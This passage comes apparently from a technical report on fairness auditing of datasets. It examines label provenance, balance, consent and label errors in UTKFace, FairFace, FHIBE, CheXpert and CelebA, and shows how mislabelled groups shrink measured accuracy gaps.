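MORPH has its own race labels, which AICIP could have copied into UTKFace for the pictures it took from there. Somebody might also have searched the web for faces by race, as Kärkkäinen and Joo suggest with their "Asian boy" example, although Zhang and colleagues mention no such search terms. Or AICIP might have trained a new network on the DEX design, but that would have required thousands of faces already labelled by race. For most of the pictures, the most likely explanation is that the human annotator looked at the face and picked a code. If so, a race label in UTKFace is one person's opinion, without the second and third votes that FairFace requires.

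The age labels are also hard to trace. DEX can't return an age above 100, so UTKFace's labels between 101 and 116 must have another origin, perhaps captions. Zhang and colleagues say they used image captions or an age estimator, but the estimator they cite is an older one by Levi and Hassner. AICIP doesn't specify whether it used the real-age or the apparent-age version of DEX. A label of "34" could therefore be a true age from a caption, a program's estimate of the person's true age, or its estimate of how old the person looks to others. The human check can't have helped much with exact years, because nobody can tell by looking whether a stranger is 34 or 37.

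This matters most when age is the target label. If DEX supplied many of the labels, a new age estimator scores well on UTKFace partly by repeating DEX's mistakes. If DEX is worse at judging the ages of, say, Black women, a model that judges them more accurately would lose points where it corrects DEX's errors.

### What "balanced" covers

Kärkkäinen and Joo mark both datasets as "balanced" in their comparison. The numbers of faces per race group look like this, with FairFace's figures added up from AlDahoul and colleagues and UTKFace's taken from *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021):

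| Group in FairFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | 18,612 (19%) | 10,078 (43%) |
| Black | 13,789 (14%) | 4,526 (19%) |
| Indian | 13,835 (14%) | 3,975 (17%) |
| East Asian | 13,837 (14%) | 3,434 (14%), all "Asian" |
| Southeast Asian | 12,210 (12%) | included in "Asian" |
| Latino | 14,990 (15%) | included in "Others" |
| Middle Eastern | 10,425 (11%) | 1,692 (7%), all "Others" |

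FairFace is close to balanced by race, though it has almost twice as many White faces as Middle Eastern ones. UTKFace has more than twice as many White faces as faces from any other group, so it is balanced only by comparison with collections like CelebA.

The FairFace column adds up to 97,698 images, 10,803 fewer than the advertised 108,501. Kärkkäinen and Joo released 86,744 training images and 10,954 validation images, and probably kept the rest as a test set. Papers that describe experiments on "108,501 images" are mostly repeating the advertised total.

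Balance by race also doesn't guarantee balance by race, gender and age together. FairFace's labels divide its pictures into 126 cells (seven races, two genders, nine age bands), and an even spread would put 688 training pictures in each. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) counts the pictures in each cell. The largest cell, White women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972 pictures, and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22. Age is the main cause of the imbalance, as the training set has 25,598 faces in their twenties and 842 over 70.

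If the validation set has the same mix, it contains about three Middle Eastern women over 70, far too few to measure accuracy on.

Researchers can work around this by discarding pictures from the large cells or by merging cells. Krug and Stober discarded pictures, capping every cell at 640, but that leaves the smallest cells as small as before. For their test of commercial classifiers, Kärkkäinen and Joo drew 7,476 faces with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group, or 534 for each pairing of race and gender. The dataset has too few people over 70 to fill six adult age bands evenly at that size, so they must have used broader ones. A band such as "50 and over" will mostly contain people in their fifties, so a model could fail on 80-year-olds without much effect on its score.

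UTKFace has no published count for every combination of race, gender and age, but the partial counts show that age and gender are correlated. In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019), which uses 23,705 UTKFace pictures, 44% of the men are over 35, compared with 27% of the women. Checking only the gender balance would miss this, because the numbers of men and women are nearly equal, at 12,391 and 11,314. If a model were worse on older faces, an auditor who didn't split the results by age would see worse results for men and attribute the gap to gender.

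That study also reduces race to White and non-White, and age to 35 or under and over 35. *DBFed* groups UTKFace's ages into FairFace's nine bands and uses the band as the prediction target. As with the resampled versions of CelebA, two papers that report gaps on UTKFace can be comparing quite different groups.

### Licenses, consent and repeated faces

Kärkkäinen and Joo limited their Flickr pictures to those with Creative Commons licenses that allow commercial use and altered versions. They released FairFace under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose as long as they credit the source. It is not clear whether the faces from Twitter and newspapers had such licenses. The Hugging Face copy has no field for a photographer's name, so its users can't credit individual photographers.

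A Creative Commons license also comes from the copyright holder, normally the photographer, and doesn't show that the people in the picture agreed to anything. Someone who appears in a stranger's Flickr photo may not know that the picture exists or that three workers have labelled their race. FairFace's training set includes 12,200 faces of children under ten, who couldn't have given meaningful consent even if asked.

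AICIP allows only non-commercial research with UTKFace. It says the images come from the internet, their copyright belongs to the original owners, and it will remove a picture if the owner gets in touch. This offer, too, is addressed to the owners of the pictures rather than the people in them.

Neither dataset has labels showing which pictures are of the same person. UTKFace draws on two collections with several photographs per person, and Kärkkäinen and Joo found more clusters of very similar faces in it than in FairFace, so some people probably appear in it more than once. An experimenter who trains privately on UTKFace can state an ε for each image but cannot work out the weaker guarantee for each person. A random split may also put the same person in both the training and test sets.

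### Newer datasets with consent or self-reported labels

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, all of whom signed a consent form and earned at least their country's minimum wage for their time. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) criticizes image sets scraped from the web without consent or payment.

The people in FHIBE reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone, and could decline to give their pronouns. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) notes that nobody can verify these answers, so Sony accepts them as given. Participants can withdraw at any time. Sony then releases a new version without their pictures and tells every user to delete the old one, though this can't undo research already done with the data.

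Asking for consent limits who can be in a dataset. Sony admitted only adults who passed a short English test, and it excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas. It aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry but ended up with too many young people and too few older ones, as FairFace did. Equal numbers would still have meant only about 40 people per group.

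It is also expensive. Collecting the pictures cost about $308,500, or $30 each, and quality checks, legal work and software cost about another $450,000. At $30 a picture, a dataset the size of FairFace would cost over $3 million.

A dataset can use self-reported labels without the consent of the people in it. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck et al., 2026) built a face recognition benchmark from public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, labelled with the race or color each had declared to the electoral authorities. A university ethics committee approved the project, but the researchers didn't recruit the politicians as participants. The labels follow the Brazilian census, whose largest category, *parda*, covers 45% of the population and has no equivalent among FairFace's seven groups. An annotator using FairFace's list would have to label these people Black, White or Latino.

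Diano and colleagues also warn that a declaration to an electoral authority isn't neutral. Brazil links electoral quotas and public campaign funding to race, which may affect what candidates declare. Self-reports are still better evidence of how people identify than a stranger's guess. For some audits, though, the stranger's guess is more relevant. If the concern is that a model treats people badly because they look Black, then how they look to others matters too.

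FHIBE isn't a replacement for FairFace or UTKFace in studies of private training, because its terms forbid using it to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. They also forbid predicting a person's gender or race from the pictures, which rules out the gender classification task Kärkkäinen and Joo used to compare their datasets. A researcher could use FHIBE to check whether a face detector trained on other data works equally well for everyone.

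## CheXpert: chest X-rays and the patient records attached to them

CheXpert's demographic labels come from a hospital's records, so unlike those in CelebA, FairFace and UTKFace, they don't depend on how someone looks in a photograph. The target labels are weaker, because a program extracted nearly all of them from radiologists' reports on the X-rays.

CheXpert, short for "Chest eXpert", contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected the images from Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centers, and the X-rays date from October 2002 to July 2017. The researchers wanted a benchmark labelled by radiologists, because the most widely used chest X-ray collection at the time relied on a program even for its test labels.

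Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021), in *Structured dataset documentation*, give the sizes of the dataset's three parts:

| Part | Patients | Images | Source of the target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 64,540 | 223,414 | A program reading reports |
| Validation | 200 | 234 | Three radiologists |
| Test | 500 | 668 | Eight radiologists |

Patients often have several images, partly because one examination, called a study, can include both a frontal and a lateral (side) view. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* counts 191,014 frontal images and 32,444 lateral ones.

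Few of these patients were healthy. Only 10% of the training images are labeled "No Finding", and 52% show a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker.

The hospital did not ask each patient for permission. It tells all patients that researchers may use their information, and US rules allow researchers to use de-identified records without individual consent. Garbin and colleagues note that patients have no way to withdraw from the dataset.

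### How a program reads a radiology report

A radiologist who examines an X-ray writes a report in ordinary prose. Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, that turns each report into labels for 14 "observations". Twelve are pathologies, such as pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion. The other two are "Support Devices" and "No Finding". The labeller works in three stages:

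1. It searches the "Impression" section, where the radiologist summarizes the main points, for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each phrase it finds as positive, negative or uncertain. It tries one set of rules for uncertainty, then the rules for negation, then a second set for uncertainty, and stops at the first match. A phrase that matches no rule counts as positive.
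3. It combines the phrases. One positive mention makes the observation positive. Without a positive mention, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If all the mentions are negative, the observation is negative, and if there are none, the label stays blank.

In the second stage, the labeller applies its first uncertainty rules before its negation rules. It therefore correctly marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) as uncertain, even though "exclude" usually signals a negative.

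Irvin and colleagues give the example of a report in which the radiologist saw a pattern in the lungs that could come from infection or scarring, ruled out pleural effusion and pneumothorax, and noted old rib fractures. The labeller marked lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain, and pleural effusion and pneumothorax as negative. It left cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) blank.

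The labeller assigns "No Finding" when a report has no positive or uncertain pathology, including some pathologies beyond the twelve that have their own labels. Every other report gets a blank for this label, so an auditor has to read that blank as "something is wrong".

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeller on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false detections. The average was 0.95 for detecting mentions, 0.90 for recognizing negatives and 0.77 for recognizing uncertainty. The lowest score for detecting mentions was also 0.77, on "No Finding", the label that the underdiagnosis rate depends on.

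### What "uncertain" does to the labels

A model that predicts yes or no can't train directly on the label "uncertain", so researchers have to choose how to treat it. For some diseases, this choice greatly changes the training data. The table shows the share of training studies that count as positive under two simple policies, and the AUC that Irvin and colleagues' models reached on the validation set after training under each.

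| Finding | Positive if "uncertain" means no | Positive if "uncertain" means yes | AUC, "no" | AUC, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 15.6% | 31.3% | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.3% | 15.8% | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or pus) | 6.8% | 19.6% | 0.932 | 0.899 |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 26.1% | 32.2% | 0.929 | 0.941 |
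| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 45.4% | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 10.8% | not tested | not tested |

With only 200 validation studies, most of these differences in AUC could be due to chance. Only the difference for atelectasis is statistically significant, and Irvin and colleagues have a plausible explanation for it. Radiologists often write that a patch on the lung may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labeller then marks both as uncertain. The radiologists who labelled the validation set often decided that such patients had atelectasis but not consolidation.

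Irvin and colleagues also tried three other policies: ignoring the uncertain labels, filling them in with a first model's predictions, and treating "uncertain" as a third answer. The last policy worked best for cardiomegaly, where many uncertain cases are borderline, and did significantly better there than ignoring the uncertain labels.

Later researchers have handled the "uncertain" labels in different ways. Berrada and colleagues count them as positive for atelectasis, edema and pleural effusion and as negative for everything else. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) leaves them out.

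If the auditor takes test images from the training set, the choice of how to handle uncertain labels affects both training and testing, because those images have uncertain labels too. Leaving the uncertain images out of the test removes many of the borderline cases, which are probably the ones a model gets wrong most often. If one group has more borderline cases than another, the measured gap could shrink without the model being any fairer.

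Blanks are more common than uncertain labels, and researchers must also decide how to treat them. Radiologists rarely list everything a patient doesn't have. The labeller found no mention of pneumonia for 88% of the training images and an explicit negative for only 1%. Most researchers, including Irvin and colleagues, treat a blank as a negative, which is sensible but means that a finding is labelled absent when the radiologist only left it out. Excluding blanks is worse for some findings. Among training images with a definite label for atelectasis, 33,376 are positive and 1,328 are negative, so a model that always predicted atelectasis would be 96% accurate on them.

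*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) uses MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from a Boston hospital, and the same labeller. Leaving out uncertain labels and blanks reduced the 230,697 images to between 12,448 and 81,015, depending on the finding.

### Seven hundred studies labelled by radiologists

For the validation set, three radiologists each rated the X-rays from 200 studies without seeing the reports, marking each observation as present, probably present, probably absent or absent. Irvin and colleagues merged the first two ratings into "positive" and the last two into "negative", then took the majority vote, so none of these labels are "uncertain" or blank.

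The test set has 500 studies, which eight radiologists rated in the same way. The majority vote of five radiologists counted as the correct answer, and the model was compared with the other three. It did better than all three on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, and worse than all three on atelectasis.

These labels are much more trustworthy than the labeller's, but there are few of them. The validation set has eight images with pneumonia, one with a lung lesion and none with a fracture. Irvin and colleagues therefore scored models on only five of the fourteen observations, the ones with an AUC in the table above. An auditor comparing age groups on the validation set would have 34 patients over 80 and 33 between 19 and 44.

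### Age, sex and a separate file for race

The main files record each patient's sex and their age in whole years at the time of the X-ray. About 44% of the patients in the training set are women, but only 41% of the images show women, because men had more X-rays each (3.7 on average, against 3.2 for women). By age, 19% of the images show people aged 19 to 44, 37% those aged 45 to 64, 28% those aged 65 to 79 and 16% those aged 80 or over. Fewer than 800 images show anyone younger than 19, which is too few to audit a model on children.

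In their May 2021 datasheet for CheXpert, Garbin and colleagues list only sex and age as demographic information and state that the dataset contains nothing that reveals racial origins. Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) has since released race labels as a separate download. The download page, *CheXpert Demo Data*, is undated but links to a July 2021 paper, so the file probably appeared that summer or later. The paper reported that models can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. Stanford released the labels so that other researchers could check this.

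Some papers did not use the new file. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, published in 2022, lists only sex and age for CheXpert, and Berrada and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these were the dataset's only demographic attributes. Their comparison of private and non-private models on CheXpert therefore has no results by race.

Stanford AIMI describes the race labels as self-reported but doesn't explain how the hospital asked, so it is unclear whether staff filled in an answer for some patients, such as those who arrived unconscious.

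The larger problem is that many patients have no usable label. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* gives the number of images in each race group. The last column shows the shares in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), which kept only White, Asian and Black patients.

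| Race | Images | Share of all images | Share in Glocker and colleagues' sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 125,990 | 56% | 78% |
| Asian | 23,384 | 10% | 15% |
| Black | 11,999 | 5% | 7% |
| Other | 62,085 | 28% | left out |

The "Other" row must include patients whose race is unknown, because the four rows add up to the whole dataset. Askari and Golnari treat "Unknown" and "Other" as separate categories and exclude both. Glocker and colleagues' sample has 42,884 patients, about a third fewer than the full dataset. Audits by race on CheXpert therefore mostly cover patients with the clearest records, and the results don't show how a model treats the rest.

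Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) also leave out "Other" in *From Detection to Mitigation*, saying the group is too small for reliable analysis. But "Other" has more images in the table than the Asian and Black groups combined, so this reason is hard to accept unless they had already removed the patients of unknown race. A better reason is that the group is a mixture, like UTKFace's "Others".

### Disease rates differ between groups

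Mottez and colleagues counted how often four findings occur in each group, using only frontal images:

| Group | Cardiomegaly | Edema | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 11.2% | 24.0% | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| Men | 12.9% | 23.6% | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| Younger than about 70 | 10.3% | 21.3% | 47.2% | 37.4% |
| Older than about 70 | 15.4% | 28.0% | 53.6% | 43.7% |
| White | 11.5% | 24.0% | 49.7% | 40.0% |
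| Asian | 12.9% | 21.2% | 49.0% | 41.5% |
| Black | 18.3% | 26.4% | 47.9% | 33.3% |

Women and men have similar rates of each finding, while older patients have higher rates of all of them. The differences by race are harder to interpret because the groups also differ in age. In Glocker and colleagues' sample, the average age is 56 for Black patients, 61 for Asian patients and 64 for White patients. Pleural effusion is more common in older people, so the lower rate among Black patients may partly reflect their age. Cardiomegaly also becomes more common with age, so age can't explain why Black patients, the youngest group, have the highest rate of it.

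Differences in disease rates can create an accuracy gap by themselves. A model that never predicted cardiomegaly, for example, would be almost seven percentage points more accurate for White patients than for Black patients. To separate such effects from real differences in performance, Glocker and colleagues resample their test set so that the groups they compare have similar ages and disease rates.

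One hospital's rates also don't carry over to another. The same labeller assigns "No Finding" to 9% of the X-rays in Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample and 31% of those in their MIMIC-CXR sample. Black patients account for 7% of the CheXpert images and about 19% of the MIMIC-CXR images. A gap measured on CheXpert describes patients who came to Stanford Hospital, most of whom were ill enough to have something visible on an X-ray, and might be quite different in a screening program for healthy people.

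### Auditing without the official test set

The official test set has the best labels, but Berrada and colleagues report that it has no demographic attributes. For their group comparison, they instead split the training set by patient ID, using the first 10% of IDs for testing, the next 10% for validation and the remaining 80% for training. This gave them about 22,000, 22,000 and 178,000 images, respectively. No patient appears in more than one part, and because the IDs are random, splitting this way shouldn't skew any of the parts.

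An auditor who does this replaces 668 expert-labeled images with 22,000 machine-labeled ones. The auditor must also retrain the model on fewer images, which is a particular problem for private training because a smaller training set needs more noise for the same ε.

Glocker and colleagues also object that a random split gives the new test set the same biases as the training set. If radiologists at the hospital had tended to overlook a disease in women, the labeller would have recorded the women they missed as healthy. A model could learn to make the same mistake, and its answer would match the test label.

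Even a large test set can contain few images of a small demographic group. Glocker and colleagues put 30% of their sample, 38,240 images, into the test set. Only 2,746 of these are of Black patients, and 312 of those have the label "No Finding". The estimate of how often a model wrongly flags healthy Black patients depends on those 312 images.

CheXpert is public, so developers may already have used it to train the model under test. Askari and Golnari note that it is part of the training data for RAD-DINO, a model for X-ray images that other researchers build on. They therefore treat RAD-DINO's results on CheXpert as a best case.

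At least some demographic records for the test patients do exist. Mottez and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, compare how often radiologists disagreed about test patients from different groups. Of the 327 patients in their group counts, 276 are White, 51 are Asian and none are Black. Even with these records, researchers couldn't use the test set to tell whether a model works as well for Black patients as for White ones.

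### Patients with many X-rays

About 35% of the patients in the training set have a single image. The 15% with six or more account for half of all the images, and 315 patients have more than 30 each, with an average of 43. People who need that many X-rays are usually very ill, so the typical image shows a sicker person than the typical patient.

As with the blond men in CelebA, many images of a few people provide less evidence than the same number of images of different people. Askari and Golnari therefore estimate the uncertainty of a gap by randomly resampling whole patients from the test set 500 times and measuring how much the gap varies. Resampling single images would make the gap look more certain than it is.

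Irvin and colleagues score a study by taking the highest probability the model gives to any of its images. Berrada and colleagues score each image separately for simplicity, so the two teams' AUCs are not directly comparable.

They also treat every image as independent during private training, so their ε applies to a single image, and the guarantee is much weaker for a patient with dozens of images. Unlike UTKFace, CheXpert records which images belong to the same patient, so a developer could use the patient as the privacy unit.

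### CheXpert Plus

Garbin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Stanford would keep the original reports private to protect patients. Stanford released them three years later as part of *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), after the team spent a year removing names, dates and other identifying details with software and 25 to 30 human reviewers. The new version covers 64,725 patients and 187,711 studies. It lacks 186 studies from the original dataset because the team couldn't recover their reports.

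CheXpert Plus has eight demographic fields: age, sex, race, ethnicity, type of insurance, body mass index, whether the patient has died and whether they need an interpreter. Ethnicity is useful because an audit limited to White, Asian and Black patients can't show how well a model performs on Hispanic patients. Researchers often use insurance as a rough sign of income, but this field gives each patient's insurance as of February 2024, up to 21 years after the X-ray. Somebody who had private insurance at 50 may by then have moved to Medicare, the US government program for older people.

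The images now also come with technical information that the 2019 release left out, including the manufacturer of the X-ray machine. An auditor can use this information to check whether a gap between groups is due to differences between machines.

The reports also let researchers make new target labels. Chambon and colleagues ran CheXbert, a neural network that labels reports, over the whole collection. They then compared CheXbert and the original labeller with radiologists. The original labeller scored an F1 of 0.92 and the best version of CheXbert 0.93 against radiologists who read the same reports, but 0.35 and 0.44 against radiologists who looked at the X-rays.

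The second comparison uses only 154 studies and averages over all fourteen observations, including very rare ones, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the drop is too large to come only from the programs' errors, since they read the reports well. Much of the disagreement must be between what radiologists write in a report and what other radiologists see in the image.

The CheXbert labels that best matched the images came from the "Findings" section of the reports, where radiologists describe in detail what they see. Only 47,328 of the 187,711 reports have this section, so an auditor using those labels would have to leave out about three-quarters of the studies.

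## Checks on the labels, and how wrong labels change a measured gap

An audit treats every group label and target label as correct. Several research teams have tested this by relabelling some of the pictures and found many mistakes. Random mistakes in the group label make a gap look smaller than it is. Mistakes in the target label can produce a gap between two groups that the model performs equally well on.

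### Labelling CelebA a second time

Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently give all forty labels to 1,000 random CelebA pictures. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the pictures for only 12 of the labels. For high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, they agreed only about half the time, as they would by guessing at random. Wu and colleagues also compared CelebA's own labels across the 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures, where both pictures in a pair should have the same labels.

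Finally, for each of the 12 labels on which people can agree, two people relabelled at least 500 pictures with each value of the label, resolved their disagreements, and counted how often CelebA's label was wrong. The table gives the results for some labels that matter in fairness studies and a few that show patterns in the errors.

| Label | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates in conflict (of 5,068) | Wrong when CelebA has "yes" | Wrong when CelebA has "no" |
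|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | not checked | not checked |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | not checked | not checked |
| Young | 169 | 190 | not checked | not checked |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | not checked | not checked |
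| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | not checked | not checked |

The two usual group labels, "Male" and "Eyeglasses", are reliable when checked, but the usual target labels are less so. Two people looking at the same faces disagreed about whether the person was smiling in one face out of seven. A model that matches CelebA's "Smiling" labels on much more than six faces in seven has therefore probably learned the labelling company's habits as well as what a smile looks like.

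Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. CelebA's "No beard" labels agree for almost 98% of the duplicate pairs, yet 39% of the people labelled as having a beard don't have one, according to the second look. Wu and colleagues suspect that short stubble caused these errors. Both images in a pair show the same celebrity, so one worker may have labelled both and made the same mistake twice.

To find out what such errors do to a model, Wu and colleagues cleaned one label, "Mouth slightly open". They relabelled the whole test set by hand, trained classifiers on the result, and used them to sort the other pictures, with people checking samples and the harder cases. In all, people looked at 60,858 pictures, and the share with an open mouth rose from 48% to 63%. Then they trained four kinds of network on different combinations of labels:

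| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94% |
| Original | Cleaned | 85–86% |
| Cleaned | Original | 85–86% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95% |

Cleaning both sets gained only about one point. The second row is more worrying. A model that seemed 94% accurate was right about 86% of the time against careful labels, because it had learned the mistakes in the original labels and the original test set counted them as correct. Wu and colleagues don't split the errors by gender, so it isn't known whether the original labels overstated the model's accuracy more for men or for women.

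### One person with two genders

CelebA labels each picture separately, so one person's pictures can carry different labels. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) measured how often this happens for the 1,000 people in the test set. Its score for an attribute is 0 when all of a person's pictures have the same label and 100 when they split evenly. The score is 10 for a man with 19 pictures marked "Male" and one that isn't.

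Liu and Guo found conflicts in CelebA's own labels, including for features that shouldn't change from one photograph to the next. A model they trained on CelebA had the same problem. Its predictions for "Male" scored about 7 on average, meaning that roughly one picture in 29 got a different answer from the model's usual one for that person. They propose giving all of a person's pictures the answer from the picture where the model is most confident. This makes the labels consistent, but an auditor who used them would be comparing one model's predictions with another's.

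The identity labels needed to group the pictures by person also contain errors. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA files the actresses Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones as one person, and that it lists some people under more than one identity. Splitting a person this way is the more serious error for private training with the person as the privacy unit, because that person gets a weaker guarantee than the stated ε. Merging two people reduces accuracy somewhat but still protects both.

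*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) describes a faster way to look for label errors than checking by hand. A program scores how plausible each label is and ranks the least plausible first. In CelebA, this method found inconsistent labels for hats, beards and even eyeglasses.

### Do face datasets agree about race?

The UTKFace labels have had much less scrutiny. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) mentions correcting "a few" wrongly labelled images by hand but gives no count. We can't use that to estimate an error rate or to judge how far to trust the race labels, which probably come from one person.

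How well programs reproduce FairFace's labels is indirect evidence of the labels' accuracy. AlDahoul and colleagues tested several systems on its 10,954 validation pictures. The classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo's team trained on FairFace matched the race label 72% of the time with seven groups and 77.7% with East and Southeast Asian merged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes both images and text, matched 68% and 76.4%, and the best system 75.7% and 81.1%. On gender, very different systems all scored between 93.6% and 95.9%. They may be getting the same faces wrong because the label is wrong or nobody could tell the person's gender from the picture. These faces likely include many of FairFace's babies and small children.

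Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, asked whether "White" or "Black" means the same thing in different datasets. They took FairFace and three other face datasets (BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), reduced each to four groups (Black, White, Asian and South Asian), and trained one classifier on each. Each classifier learns its dataset's unwritten rules for assigning race, so comparing their predictions for the same face shows how those rules differ.

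The FairFace classifier was right on 86% of held-out FairFace pictures and on 78% to 87% of pictures in the other collections. The other three classifiers were right on 64%, 64% and 75% of FairFace's pictures. FairFace's everyday photographs are harder to classify than the celebrity pictures in some of the other sets, which must explain part of the three classifiers' lower accuracy.

Khan and Fu then measured agreement among the four classifiers using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

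| Group | FairFace pictures | Average over the four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.60 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.44 | 0.615 |

"White" is the least consistent group, and in most audits it is the one that everyone else is compared with.

The classifiers may disagree because the datasets have different labeling rules, or because each classifier has seen too few kinds of faces. Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. These three classifiers usually agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, despite having a third of the pictures. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules differ. This doesn't quite follow, because three random parts of one dataset also lack the same kinds of faces, so classifiers trained on them could make the same mistakes about those faces.

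In their last experiment, Khan and Fu collected 27 to 49 pictures from each of eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochi people (0.35). They argue from these results that the datasets encode stereotypes, so that a "Black" label reliably picks out people who look like the annotators' idea of a Black person. The samples are small, but if they are right, an audit by race can miss a model's failures on people who don't fit the stereotype.

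People have similar trouble sorting faces by race. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), 19 people labelled White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones.

### Checking CheXpert by patient group

Chambon and colleagues found that labels taken from a radiologist's report can differ greatly from what other radiologists see in the image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested this on 120 CheXpert images. One expert disagreed with the label on 61 of them and another on 60. At least one of the two disagreed on 70 images, so both disagreed on 51.

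The same study looked at why experts disagreed with the labels. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection that uses the same labeller, at least one expert disputed the labels on 71 of 120 images. In 61 cases the written report supported the expert, so the labeller had misread it. Common causes were unusual negations and remarks taken out of context.

How researchers treat the label "uncertain" also changes how well the labels agree with those of experts. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) scored the labeller against the expert labels in CheXpert's test set. For atelectasis, its F1 was 0.30 when "uncertain" counted as no and 0.51 when it counted as yes. A newer labeller, VisualCheXbert, reached 0.63.

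For an audit, it matters more whether the labels are worse for some patients than for others. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labeller had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% described a patient without findings. Label accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women or between ethnic groups, but it did differ significantly by age. It was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, the group for which the researchers' models also performed worst.

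The underdiagnosis rate is calculated from this label. The radiologist saw only the reports and checked only those marked healthy, so the study doesn't measure how often healthy reports were wrongly marked as abnormal. The figures could also differ at Stanford.

Mottez and colleagues infer from CheXpert that label noise probably isn't a major cause of the gaps between groups. On average, 9.3% of the eight radiologists who labeled the test set disagreed with the majority about a male patient, and 9.6% about a female one. The figures were 8.8% for younger patients, 10.0% for older ones, 9.6% for White patients and 8.7% for Asian ones.

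That inference is limited because the comparison includes no Black patients. It also measures disagreement among experts, while nearly all the training labels, and the test labels in most group audits, come from the program that reads reports.

### How wrong group labels shrink a gap

Suppose a model is right for a share *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B. Suppose also that a share *p* of the people labelled A really belong to B, and a share *q* of those labelled B really belong to A. If the model does as well on mislabelled people as on the rest of their true group, an auditor will measure:

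- for A, (1 − p)·a + p·b
- for B, (1 − q)·b + q·a

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − p − q) · (a − b)

If the true accuracies are 95% for group A and 85% for group B, with p = 5% and q = 20%, the auditor measures 94.5% for A and 87% for B. The true gap is 10 points, and the measured gap is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 points.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* that the same scaling holds for gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity. For equal opportunity, p and q must describe the people whose true answer is positive, because the measure covers only them. If p and q add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the measured gap is zero.

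With CelebA's "Male" label, p is 4.2% and q is 0.2%, so the measured gap is about 96% of the true gap. A low overall error rate can still hide much of the gap when the group an audit is meant to protect is small. If a dataset has 900 people in A and 100 in B, and each person has a 5% chance of being mislabelled, the label B goes on average to 95 people from B and 45 from A. About a third of the people labelled B are then from A, and the measured gap is only about 67% of the true gap.

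The formula also applies to private training. The private and non-private models are tested on the same labels, so label errors shrink both gaps, and the difference between them, by the same factor. If private training widens the true gap by 6 points and label errors shrink gaps to 75% of their true size, the measured gap will widen by 4.5 points, which is still the correct direction.

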